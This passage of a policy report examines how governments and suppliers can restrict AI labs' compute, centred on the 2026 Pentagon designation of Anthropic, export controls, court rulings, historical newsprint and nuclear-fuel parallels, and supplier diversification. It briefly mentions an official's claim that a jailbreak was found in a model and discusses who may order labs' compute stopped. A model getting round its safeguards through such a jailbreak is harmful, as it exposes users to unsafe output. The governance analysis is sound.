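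Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. In a social media post the next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X. The government's personnel office blocked Claude the same day, and within a week the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models.

The justification came afterwards, in a four-page memorandum that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, signed on 2 March. Michael, who had been negotiating the contract with Amodei, warned in it that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations. In court, Anthropic gave evidence that it can't access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the government didn't dispute this. The government then argued that Anthropic might deliver a sabotaged version in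 future.

Two days after writing the memorandum, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract. He wrote "I think we are very close here".

### What military contractors had to stop doing

Hegseth's post went much further than the formal documents that followed it. The table shows what each required and whether it would have stopped a cloud company with military contracts from renting chips to Anthropic.

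| Document, 2026 | What it barred | Would it stop a cloud renting chips to Anthropic? |
|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's post, 27 February | Any commercial activity between military contractors and Anthropic | Yes |
| Letter under section 3252, received 4 March | Anthropic as a contractor or subcontractor on national security systems | No |
| Notice under section 4713, received 4 March | Anthropic's products in the Pentagon procurements it covered | No |
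| Memorandum from the Pentagon's chief information officer, 5 March | Anthropic's products in Pentagon systems and in contractors' Pentagon work, after at most 180 days | No |

Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Anthropic's models and also rent it compute. The formal documents restricted only the reselling, and only for military work. But Hegseth wrote that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", which, taken literally, covered all chip rentals to Anthropic too. Lin called this a secondary boycott.

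The government later conceded that no statute allowed the ban, and asked Lin to assume that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote. But the formal documents hadn't withdrawn the ban, and at a hearing in March the government's lawyer refused to agree to an order against it. Lin also saw that the Pentagon could enforce such a ban without a statute by quietly giving no more contracts to companies that ignored it.

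Amazon, Google and Microsoft ignored the broad version of the ban. In early March, each said it would keep offering Claude to customers outside military work, and all three remained among Anthropic's largest compute suppliers. SpaceX, also a military contractor, first rented chips to Anthropic in May, after Lin suspended the ban.

The cloud companies had more to lose by obeying the Pentagon than by refusing. The Pentagon's cloud contract is worth up to $9 billion, shared among four companies, while by November Anthropic had promised the three cloud companies at least $276.2 billion. The Pentagon would have had a better chance of making them comply if the rest of the government had joined in, since an export licence or an antitrust case can matter more to a cloud company than a military contract. The companies also didn't have to resist for long. On 26 March, Lin (2026) issued a preliminary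 injunction that restored the position of 27 February. It took effect a week later and left the Pentagon free to choose another AI supplier.

### Two courts and two definitions of a risk

Anthropic had to sue in two places because Hegseth had used two statutes. It filed both cases on 9 March.

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic challenged | The section 3252 designation and the two social media orders | The section 4713 designation |
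| Who can be a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate one |
| First ruling | 26 March: Lin suspended the government's actions | 8 April: the court refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: Anthropic won nearly all its claims | 25 September: Anthropic lost by two votes to one |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for criticising it | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
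| Notice | Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first | A chance to respond afterwards was enough |

Lin's main finding in the San Francisco case was that section 3252 concerns covert acts, and that a company that openly insists on a contract term isn't a saboteur. She also found that the Pentagon had broken its own procedure, because Michael had written the risk assessment, a job the rules give to the under secretary for intelligence. Hegseth had declared that no milder measure would work, but the record didn't show that anyone had considered one.

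The judges in Washington read section 4713 much more broadly. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the Pentagon can't keep using old versions indefinitely. The majority considered this enough to meet the definition, even though Anthropic has no remote switch and may have good intentions.

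In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that "manipulate" should imply deception, since it comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), she warned that under the majority's reading a contractor becomes a risk merely by being willing and able to enforce its own terms. CCIA is a trade association of technology companies, which have an interest in the narrower reading. But Henderson's point is strong, because nearly every software company sells its products under set terms and releases new versions.

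The Pentagon's worry about a military supplier keeping control over lawful uses of its product is also reasonable. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, complains that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty this creates. (AFPI, the America First Policy Institute, is a think tank close to Trump, and Thayer filed a brief supporting the government.) A lab that rents from SpaceX has much the same worry about its supplier. The Pentagon could deal with its own worry by buying from someone else. Lin's orders always allowed this, and Anthropic had offered to help.

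The broad reading could eventually affect cloud companies as well. A cloud company that reserves the right to suspend customers can "deny" the military a system's function, at least on a literal reading. If the Pentagon ever argued this, cloud companies would find it risky to enforce their terms against the military, or perhaps to refuse it a favour.

Under the rulings, the ban on commercial activity, the order to all federal agencies and Anthropic's section 3252 designation are unlawful. But the section 4713 designation has remained in force since March, so the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and keep contractors from using it in Pentagon work. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions on the narrower statute she considered.

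On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The government has also appealed Lin's March injunction, but the two sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

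### Removal in practice

Hegseth allowed the Pentagon six months from 27 February to replace Claude, but the switch took longer. On 11 September, officials expected to move the last classified work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Pentagon therefore needed about seven months to switch, although it had many other suppliers to choose from.

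Parts of the military set their own deadlines. In July, Breaking Defense obtained a memo in which the Air Force Research Laboratory told contractors to remove all Anthropic products by 1 September. *US Air Force internally orders full removal of Anthropic* (2026), a summary of that report by the Taiwanese outlet TechNews, describes the date as earlier than the Pentagon's. The chief information officer's 180 days would also have ended on 1 September, so the Pentagon had presumably postponed its deadline.

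Other officials wanted more of Anthropic's technology at the same time. According to news reports filed in Lin's court, the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model around April. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* that parts of the agency lost access to the model's successor, Mythos 5, in June amid the supply-chain dispute.

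Many private companies were more cautious than the law required. Over a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted it with doubts about the designation. One partner switched to a competing model for a non-defence contract with the Food and Drug Administration. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

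If officials ever issued a vague order about compute, small GPU clouds might follow its apparent meaning. Amazon has the lawyers and revenue to settle on a different reading, but a GPU cloud that depends on its next shipment of Nvidia chips may not want to take that risk.

### The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June the US government used export controls to order Anthropic to limit foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both models (DiMolfetta, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order*, 13 June 2026). The company probably went further than the order required because an online service can't easily tell which of its users are foreign nationals, and a mistake would break the law.

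The suspension lasted about two and a half weeks. On 1 July, Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the controls and that both models were available again (Edwards, 2026, *Anthropic Restores Access to Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*).

In October, Michael told The Information that the government had discovered a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to pull the model back. He said the company was under export controls within two hours. Stan (2026), in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, reports that Michael called such controls an appropriate way to deal with companies that don't cooperate. Michael pointed to past limits on exporting encryption and said the government had many other tools, including enforcement by the Justice Department.

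Michael is an interested party. He wrote the memorandum behind the March designation, and the government abandoned the memorandum's main technical claim in court. By October he was also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House group, where he is responsible for relations with the labs. He would benefit if labs believed that the government can act in two hours. That speed is still plausible, because the Commerce Department only needs to send a letter.

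The June order restricted access to two models but didn't limit Anthropic's compute, so Anthropic could keep training new models and serving its older ones on the same chips. The episode shows that the government can get a model offline quickly when the lab obeys a formal order, even if the lab has just refused an informal request. A compute cutoff would matter if a lab also disobeyed the formal order or had lost control of its model, neither of which happened in June.

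It is unclear whether export law could be used to cut off an American lab's compute at home, because Amazon generally exports nothing when it rents chips in Virginia to an American company. Officials would have a better argument about a lab's data centres abroad, or about foreign nationals on its staff, because sharing controlled technology with them can count as an export. An order restricting that sharing could seriously harm a lab that employs many foreign researchers.

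The June order is the year's most encouraging episode for people who want a safety brake on AI labs. If Michael's account is right, officials saw a dangerous fault, acted the same day and lifted the controls within weeks. The March designation supports the case against giving officials this power, since a judge found that they had punished a lab for publicly defending limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Michael took part in the March designation and defended the June order, so a lab can't assume that different people will be in charge of the good and bad uses of this power.

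### The November 2026 rule on AI chips

The Commerce Department's new interim final rule on AI chips requires licences for chips going to Malaysia and four other countries, and covers data centres renting to Chinese companies. The rule was public by 16 November (Dille 2026, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*) and took effect on 19 November. An agency can put an interim final rule into force before it has dealt with public comments.

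The part about data centres extends government control to chip rentals, which export law had traditionally treated as a service. A cloud company in Malaysia that wants more Nvidia chips now has to consider how the Commerce Department views its customers.

The rule is aimed at China, but it could also slow down an American lab. It doesn't stop the lab from renting chips in America, but a lab that wants new capacity in Malaysia presumably has to wait until its supplier gets a licence. Officials can delay a licence without giving a reason that the lab could challenge.

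The rule also gives the government more influence over a cloud company's other decisions. Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle all want to build or sell abroad, and they know the officials who approve their exports work for the same administration that dislikes Anthropic. Nobody has shown that an official has linked a chip licence to how a cloud company treats a lab, but after Michael's remarks in October, a cloud company could reasonably wonder whether an official might do so.

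### Legal limits on the government

The clearest limit is statutory authority. In 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Eight weeks later, the Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. Hegseth's ban on commercial activity failed for a similar reason. This limit works best against an open order that exceeds the law. A careful official can avoid it by choosing a statute with a broader definition, such as section 4713.

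Due process gives a company the right to hear the case against it and respond, but this often only delays an official's action. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the Pentagon should have given Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, proper notice before labelling it a Chinese military company. The court left the label in place while the Pentagon reconsidered. In Anthropic's case, the same court treated any failure to give notice as harmless, because Anthropic had since made its arguments to the Pentagon, which rejected them.

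Free-speech law is the best protection against officials who pressure a lab through its suppliers. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a regulator may not pressure insurance companies into dropping a client because of its political views. A lab could make the same argument if an official pushed a cloud provider to drop it, but it would have to prove that the official caused the cutoff. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, decided the same year, the Court rejected a case about pressure on social networks because the plaintiffs couldn't trace their harm to particular officials.

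Anthropic had unusually good evidence of motive because Trump and Hegseth had expressed their anger in public posts, which Lin relied on heavily. The judges in Washington accepted that Anthropic's public advocacy was protected speech but still found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract term. A lab would have less evidence of motive if officials kept their anger private.

Property law gives little protection to a lab that rents its chips. During the First World War, the US government requisitioned a steel company's entire output of plate, and a trading company called Omnia lost a valuable contract to buy some of it. The Supreme Court decided in 1923 that the government owed Omnia nothing, because it had taken the steel and not the contract. If a government took over a cloud provider's chips in an emergency, it would probably have to pay the provider, but a lab with a contract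 for those chips might get no compensation from the government.

### When a ruling comes too late

These limits help a lab less if it cannot wait for a court ruling. Anthropic sued ten days after Hegseth's post and won its first ruling 17 days later, which is quick for a lawsuit against the government. The injunction took effect on 2 April, 34 days after the post.

If cloud providers had obeyed Hegseth and refused Anthropic new chips while its rivals' compute kept growing 4.6-fold a year, Anthropic's compute relative to theirs would have fallen to about 87% of its earlier level by 2 April. Without a preliminary injunction, it would have fallen to about 47% by the time of Judge Lin's main ruling in August, and winning then would not have made up for the lost months. If the providers had also switched off the chips Anthropic was already using, most of its customers would have lost access to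 Claude in the first week.

Emergency rulings are also unpredictable. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the military's needs during a war (*Order*, 2026). Less than two weeks earlier, Lin had reached the opposite result in the parallel case. A lab with a strong claim could easily end up before the less sympathetic court.

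Courts also have less power over a supplier's decisions than over the government's. A court can cancel an official's order, but it can't easily make a nervous cloud company renew a contract or offer more chips.

Anthropic was able to refuse the Pentagon partly because the Pentagon was a fairly small customer. Its 2025 agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, though Anthropic feared the wider ban would cost it billions in 2026. A credible threat to its compute would have put nearly all its revenue at risk. The company might then have accepted the clause, with no designation, lawsuit or public record of the government's demand.

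The delay before a court rules also helps a government that wants to stop a dangerous model, because it can act before a judge hears the lab's case. The June controls lasted about as long as Anthropic waited in March between filing its lawsuit and getting its first ruling. Courts have almost no chance to block an order that short, whether officials issue it to contain a dangerous model or to frighten a lab.

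## How governments used control of newsprint and nuclear fuel

Little evidence exists on whether AI labs change their behaviour to please their suppliers, and most of their contracts are only a few years old. The newspaper and nuclear power industries have longer records. From 1935 to 1990, a state company controlled the Mexican press's supply of newsprint, the cheap paper that newspapers use. From 1954 until the law changed in 1964, the US government owned the fuel in every American nuclear power station, including those built by private companies. Most Mexican newspapers avoided criticising the government, while the American power companies had little reason to fear losing their fuel.

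### Mexico's state paper company

Mexico's state monopoly on newsprint began when publishers asked the government for help against a private monopoly. In the early 1930s they depended on a paper mill called San Rafael, which import duties protected from foreign competition. Hernández Toledo's *El papel del Estado. La política papelera mexicana* describes their complaints. The daily *Excélsior* wrote in 1935 that San Rafael charged 23 centavos a kilo for bad paper, when better European paper would cost 19 delivered, before duty. The mill also had political influence, because several newspapers owed it money. *La Prensa* defended it fiercely, and the economist Jesús Silva Herzog later wrote that the newspaper would have had to close if San Rafael had demanded repayment.

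On 11 August 1935 a group of publishers demanded duty-free imports and state intervention in the industry. Ten days later President Lázaro Cárdenas created a state monopoly instead, the Productora e Importadora de Papel (PIPSA). The government held 51% of the shares and appointed most of the board, and the main newspapers held the other 49%.

PIPSA bought newsprint in bulk from Canada and Germany, sold it cheaply and gave new publishers easy credit. By its own count, the number of newspapers rose from 51 to 179 in the capital and from 123 to 211 in the rest of the country between 1935 and 1936. Subsidised paper seems to have allowed publishers to enter the market who could hardly have started without it, much as state-supplied chips allowed Motif to enter South Korea's AI contest.

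But according to Silva Herzog, Finance Minister Narciso Bassols had wanted PIPSA as a way to control newspapers that harmed the country. The easy credit made this possible without open censorship. Flatly refusing to sell paper to a critic would have plainly violated the Mexican constitution's protection of the press, but PIPSA could insist that the critic pay its bills on time while letting friendlier newspapers run up debts. A newspaper that had come to rely on paying late might then run out of paper.

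In Mexico News Daily's *‘Mexican Watchdogs’*, the historian Andrew Paxman says that the head of PIPSA would sometimes tell a newspaper that had become too critical, "I'm sorry, there's no paper for you next week".

### Critics who lost their paper

The left-wing magazine *Política* closed at the end of 1967. Sánchez Sierra (2015) writes in *Virilidad y Subjetividad revolucionaria* that the government had gradually restricted the supplies the magazine needed for each fortnightly issue.

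The next year another magazine, *Por Qué?*, reported that police and soldiers were killing student protesters, while the big newspapers repeated the official version. PIPSA refused to sell it newsprint. Smith (2018), in *Por Qué, Por Qué?*, adds that secret agents bullied printing firms into dropping the magazine and that masked gunmen stole thousands of copies. The magazine must have found paper elsewhere. It switched to a poorer grade, halved its price and, by the authorities' own estimate, sold about 200,000 copies an issue.

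The third case comes from Alejandro Junco, publisher of the Monterrey newspaper *El Norte*. He told the Los Angeles Times, for its article *Mexico Allows Newspapers to Import Own Newsprint*, that in August 1974 PIPSA cut his supply to 17% of the previous month's level while his competitors could buy as much as they liked. Junco campaigned against PIPSA's monopoly for two decades, so he was not neutral, but the figure is specific and the newspaper was well known for its independence. *El Norte* survived, and in 1993 it gained a sister paper, *Reforma*, in Mexico City.

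Two of the three publications outlasted the attempt to deny them paper. Cutoffs alone understate PIPSA's power, though, because most Mexican newspapers never gave it a reason to cut them off.

### Why most newspapers stayed quiet

*Smith, Mexican Press and Civil Society* (González de Bustamante 2021), a review of Benjamin Smith's history of the period, summarises the usual explanation. Owners came to depend on cheap newsprint, the government threatened to take it away if coverage became too critical, and journalists in the capital "knew their limits". A publisher who expects to lose next month's newsprint over one article gives up little by dropping the article. Officials then don't have to make a threat, so the archives will contain no record of one.

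In *Prensa y poder político en México*, the journalist Rodríguez Munguía examines government files from 1960 to 1980. He accepts that officials used paper and broadcasting licences to intimidate the press, but argues that in most cases owners and journalists kept quiet by choice and even applauded the government's decisions. The files include their letters of congratulation. Luis Javier Solana, a veteran of the press, thought newspapers were "more submissive than governments demanded" (from a collection of interviews, quoted in Paxman, 2021, *The Challenges to Mexico's Press, Past and Present*).

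It is hard to tell whether editors acted out of fear or friendship, because either could produce the same front page. A letter of congratulation goes further than fear of losing paper would require, which supports Rodríguez Munguía's view, but people who depend on a patron also write flattering letters. The newspapers also got state advertising, and ministries routinely handed reporters envelopes of cash, so paper was one of several favours they stood to lose.

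Provincial newspapers are partial evidence that dependence on PIPSA was not enough to silence a newspaper. Many of them also bought paper from PIPSA, but Smith found that they criticised the government more often than newspapers in the capital did, and at greater risk. At least 20 journalists outside the capital were murdered between 1940 and 1970. Personal closeness to the government probably mattered more than dependence on PIPSA, although small newspapers also used less paper and might have found it elsewhere more easily.

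The end of the monopoly is another test of how much control over paper mattered. In April 1990 President Carlos Salinas let newspapers import their own paper, subject to a 15% tariff. In 1992 an article in *Nieman Reports* still called self-censorship the main tool for suppressing ideas in Mexico. The press did become much more critical over the decade, but Paxman gives several reasons besides paper. Salinas wanted to look democratic while he negotiated a trade agreement with the United States and Canada, the agreement brought foreign advertisers whose money could replace the government's, and people who had been students in 1968 were now editors.

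The Mexican evidence suggests that control of paper, together with money and friendship, helped keep newspapers obedient, and that removing this control did not make them independent at once. An AI lab that found a second cloud company might likewise stay careful if it still wanted government contracts. Counting cutoffs would also reveal little about this effect among labs. Better evidence would be products that labs dropped or criticisms they kept to themselves, but these are much harder to find.

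### India's quotas and the Supreme Court

India rationed newsprint by published rules, so publishers had specific rules to challenge in court. In *Sakal Papers (P) Ltd., and Others vs. The Union of India* (1961), the Supreme Court of India ruled for a publisher that had challenged a law setting the number of pages a newspaper could have according to its price. The government then issued an order in 1962 prohibiting newspapers from using more newsprint than an official called the Controller authorised.

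The policy for 1972–73 went further. It limited daily newspapers to ten pages and stopped groups that owned several newspapers from starting another or moving paper between the ones they had. A newspaper with enough paper for 100,000 copies of ten pages could not print 50,000 copies of twenty pages instead, although that would have used the same amount.

In October 1972, in *Bennett Coleman v. Union of India*, the Supreme Court of India struck down these restrictions by four votes to one because they violated the constitution's guarantees of free speech and equality. The majority accepted that a government may ration a scarce import, but held that once a publisher had its fair share of newsprint, the government could not tell it how many pages to print or which of its titles should get the newsprint. Officials had meant to regulate trade, but the majority judged the restrictions by their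 direct effect, which was to restrict newspapers.

The government said it wanted to help small newspapers and keep a few large groups from dominating the press, which was a respectable aim. Justice K. K. Mathew, who dissented, thought that spreading scarce paper among more newspapers could serve free speech. A government that reserved chips for small AI labs would make much the same argument. Under the majority's distinction, it could set each lab's share of chips but could not decide what the lab did with them.

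The ruling came about seven months into a policy year and left the quotas in place. The government could also disrupt newspapers by cutting their electricity. Officials did this to many of Delhi's papers on the night of 25 June 1975, as Prime Minister Indira Gandhi imposed a state of emergency. *The Statesman* and the *Hindustan Times* still came out the next morning because a different local utility supplied their power. By the time the others had electricity again, government censors were at work.

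### The government's uranium in private reactors

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private American companies build and run nuclear reactors, but the government kept ownership of all enriched uranium and plutonium. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated the industry, leased fuel to the companies. They paid 4% of the fuel's value each year, later 4.75%, and also paid for the uranium they used up. The government also owned the plutonium that formed in the reactors and paid the companies a set price for it.

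Every licence stated that the company had no title to the fuel. The Commission could take it back in a war or national emergency, and nobody was allowed to use it to build a weapon. These terms gave the government more control over a power company than any cloud company has over an AI lab.

The Commission seems to have used that power mostly to grant favours. There is no well-known case of it withholding fuel to punish an American power company. From 1955 it waived the lease charge for up to seven years for companies that joined its programme to demonstrate new reactor types. The waiver steered companies towards designs the Commission wanted to try, but they were free not to join. Commonwealth Edison, for example, built its Dresden plant near Chicago outside the programme.

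The law had made the material scarce because the government wanted it for bombs. By 1964 the government had more than it needed, and in January President Lyndon Johnson announced a 25% cut in enriched uranium production. Leasing tied up public money in a growing private industry, and the government charged a lower rate than most companies paid to borrow. Officials could also use licences to check safety and guard against theft, whoever owned the fuel. In August 1964 Congress allowed private ownership and required power companies to own their fuel by mid-1973.

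Power companies that owned their fuel still depended on the government, which ran the only American plants that could enrich uranium for them. The 1964 law required the Commission to refuse to enrich foreign uranium for American reactors as far as necessary to protect American mines. The government phased out the resulting ban between 1977 and 1984. The ban let the government steer every power company at once, but the rule was public and applied equally to competitors. Similarly, an AI lab that buys its own chips still depends on TSMC for the next ones.

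The Commission's friendliness toward the industry also made it a questionable safety regulator. It badly wanted private companies to build reactors, which gave it a reason to be lenient. In 1956 it approved construction of the Fermi reactor near Detroit although its own safety advisers had expressed doubts. In 1974 Congress split the agency and assigned safety regulation to a new body with no duty to promote the industry.

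### Other sources, stocks and what the supplier wanted

The Commission and the power companies both wanted working reactors, but Mexico's government wanted favourable coverage, which a publisher could provide with almost no harm to his business. A demand like Mexico's is the dangerous kind for an AI lab, because the lab could give in with little harm to its business and without breaking a contract.

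Even a superpower's control over nuclear fuel weakened when the buyer had a second supplier. In 1963 the United States promised to supply fuel for 30 years to Tarapur, a power station near Bombay. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and in 1978 Congress required buyers of such exports to open all their nuclear sites to international inspectors. India refused, American deliveries became slow and uncertain, and in 1982 France took over the supply with American agreement. India kept its other sites closed. The case is discouraging for people who favour compute controls for safety, because the pressure failed even though many would support its aim.

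Stocks buy time. If a publisher's normal monthly use counts as 1,

months until the paper runs out = stock ÷ (monthly use − monthly deliveries)

If a hypothetical publisher had two months' paper in its warehouse and its deliveries were cut to 17% of normal, as at *El Norte*, its paper would last about 2.4 months (2 ÷ (1 − 0.17)). If it also halved its pages, the paper would last about six months (2 ÷ (0.5 − 0.17)), long enough to look for paper abroad or go to court. A nuclear power station has even more time, because it typically runs for a year or more between refuellings.

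A lab that rents compute can't save this week's processing time for next month, as a publisher can save newsprint. Its supplier can also cut it off remotely in minutes, much as officials in Delhi cut off newspapers' electricity. Buying and keeping chips helps, but unlike newsprint, which is just as useful a year later, chips lose value to a lab when its rivals have newer ones.

Most compute also comes from private companies. There are several, so a lab that one turns away can try another, which Mexican publishers usually could not do. But constitutional guarantees of free speech restrain governments and generally don't stop a cloud company from dropping a customer. Private suppliers can also use a customer's debt, as San Rafael did with *La Prensa*, and Anthropic's chip leases let it run up a debt to Broadcom. When Salinas offered to sell PIPSA in 1989, Mexico's publishers objected because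 they thought a private monopoly would be worse than the state's.

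## Reducing dependence on one supplier and dividing the power to stop compute

Labs can protect themselves against a supplier much as publishers did, by arranging another source before they need it. The largest labs already spend heavily on this. But having another source makes a lab harder to stop if its model turns out to be dangerous. Anyone who wants labs to be independent but still wants to be able to stop them has to decide who may order a stop and under what conditions.

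### One model on four kinds of chip

A second cloud helps a lab only if the lab's software runs on that cloud's chips. Anthropic divides work among four kinds of chip using software that its prospectus calls a "proprietary orchestration layer". According to Forlini, this software also helps keep Anthropic's costs down.

Anthropic hasn't published the details, but any such system has to work in roughly the same way. Engineers prepare a version of the model for each type of chip, because each type has its own compiler (the program that turns code into instructions for the chip) and needs its own hand-tuned routines. They test that the versions give equally good answers. The software then tracks which chips are free and what they cost, sends each job to a suitable group of chips, and moves work elsewhere when a site fails.

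Maintaining versions for several types of hardware creates more opportunities for error. In August 2025, a configuration error on Anthropic's TPU servers made Claude occasionally insert Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Anthropic described this fault and two others in *A postmortem of three recent issues*, and explained that it has to test every infrastructure change on all the types of hardware it uses.

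OpenAI is working on similar software. The Information reported in June 2026 that Sachin Katti, who leads its compute work, was open to sharing it publicly. Sharing it would help small labs most, since few of them can spend years working on four versions of everything.

Anthropic also keeps adding suppliers. It plans to buy up to 2 gigawatts of AMD capacity, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026). It signed a $10 billion agreement with Volta, a start-up then seven months old. *Anthropic's scramble for compute is reshaping how AI labs finance their chips* (Hsiao, 2026) compares this way of buying compute to a hedging strategy. The comparison is fair, but the hedge works only if the compute arrives when Anthropic needs it, and a company as young as Volta might deliver late or not at all.

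### Anthropic Direct

Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, Anthropic puts together its own data centres by renting a building with electricity, leasing the chips separately and paying another company to run the site. It commits to the building first and to the chips later. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) explains that Anthropic normally orders compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, so a building that can take any of four kinds of chip lets it postpone choosing the chips.

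In November 2025, Anthropic announced $50 billion of custom-built data centres in Texas and New York with Fluidstack (Anthropic, 2025). The first Anthropic Direct site began operating in 2026.

Anthropic owns very little of the computing infrastructure it uses. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Macquarie, an Australian financial group, and GIC, a Singaporean sovereign wealth fund, will own and pay for one group of new sites, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*. TeraWulf is leasing Anthropic about 401 megawatts in Kentucky for 20 years, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The Information's *Anthropic in Talks to Cement Control Over More Data Centers* reports that Anthropic has also discussed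 renting up to a gigawatt from a developer controlled by the investment firm Apollo.

These landlords have less reason than a cloud company to cut Anthropic off. Macquarie and GIC don't sell a competing model, and developers borrow against the promised rent to pay for construction. A 20-year lease is also much longer than the 90 days' notice in the SpaceX contract.

But each site now depends on four companies: the landlord, the operator, the power supplier and the owner of the chips. Any of them could stop it. If each has a 2% chance of failing in a given year, the site has about an 8% chance of stopping, compared with 2% if one equally reliable company did everything. Anthropic gains from this arrangement only if its sites don't all depend on the same four companies.

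That condition looks weakest for chips, because few companies can supply as many as Anthropic needs. 22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, estimates that chips made with Broadcom will make up more than 70% of Anthropic's fleet by the end of the decade. Anthropic would then depend less on any one cloud and more on Broadcom and Google.

Some of the money also comes from the same companies. Besides Broadcom's $42 billion, Forlini lists potential financing of $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. One financing vehicle that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic has about $35 billion of debt, and Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of it.

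22V Research puts recent deals for rented compute at about $16 million per megawatt a year, and a building with power but no chips at about $2 million. For 400 megawatts, that is $6.4 billion a year against $0.8 billion. Anthropic still has to spend most of the $5.6 billion difference on leasing chips and paying someone to run them, but it may avoid paying the cloud company's profit margin.

In return for a lower risk of losing compute it needs, Anthropic takes on the risk of owing money for compute it doesn't need. Some of the power and building contracts run for 20 years, and its chip leases from Broadcom run for five. Anthropic has to pay for certain capacity whether or not it uses it, and it covers fuel costs at some sites with no upper limit.

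### What lab C gains by moving

In the earlier three-lab example, cloud X could stop labs A and C. Suppose C now moves 30 points of its compute from X to Y.

| | X | Y | Z | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 50% | 30% | 20% | 2.6 |
| Lab B | 40% | 60% | – | 1.9 |
| Lab C before the move | 70% | – | 30% | 1.7 |
| Lab C after the move | 40% | 30% | 30% | 2.9 |
| All three after the move | 43% | 40% | 17% | 2.7 |
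| Labs that lose at least half | A | B | none | |

X alone can now stop only A. But an order to both X and Y would still take 70% of C's compute, and a cutoff at a factory that makes the chips for all three clouds would still affect all three labs. C has protected itself against a dispute with X, but not against government action or a blockade of Taiwan. It is also slightly more exposed in one way, because Y and Z together could now take 60% of its compute instead of 30%.

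If C spends $10 billion a year on compute, the part it moves from X to Y costs $3 billion a year. If Y charges 10% more than X, C pays an extra $300 million a year. If C also owes X a final year of minimum payments, it pays another $3 billion for chips it no longer uses. Waiting for X's contract to end avoids that payment but leaves C exposed to X for another year.

It also matters which work C moves. If C serves its customers from Y but keeps all its training on X, a break with X stops the training of its next model while its products keep running.

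Keeping a spare copy of the weights with another company is much cheaper because storage costs little compared with chips, but each copy gives thieves another target. If each storage site has an independent 2% chance of theft each year, a lab with three sites has a 5.9% chance of having its weights stolen that year. Encrypting the spare copies and keeping the keys elsewhere should remove most of the added risk. Longer notice requires no engineering, but a supplier will probably want a higher price or a longer commitment in exchange.

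### Training over many sites

A lab that uses three cloud providers can still lose its largest training run if that run has to happen at a single site. Ordinary training is hard to spread across sites because the chips exchange results after every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model with 671 billion parameters this way over home internet connections would take about 5,000 years.

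A method called DiLoCo greatly reduces the traffic between training sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps. The sites then average their changes, and each continues from the result.

Splitting training across sites makes it less efficient. Epoch AI finds that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the training compute. Under a naive projection, training across 10,000 sites would require six times as much compute as central training. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports better results, with eight separate groups of chips matching central training on models of up to 9 billion parameters. Frontier models are far larger, so a lab should expect some loss of efficiency.

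*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that developers have already trained several frontier models across more than one data centre, including some of Google's Gemini models. In *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, Epoch AI argues that companies could link smaller data centres in different regions when no single place has enough electricity. Spreading a training run across sites protects it from a local power failure, but it reduces the lab's dependence on one supplier only if the sites belong to different suppliers.

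Other groups train models over the ordinary internet with no central owner. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such run by compute as of March 2026. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200s could join without permission, and software scored each participant's contribution before adding it to the model. Participants compressed the data they sent more than 146-fold. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for a similar-sized model that Meta released in 2023.

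A common rule of thumb makes it possible to compare such runs with frontier models:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

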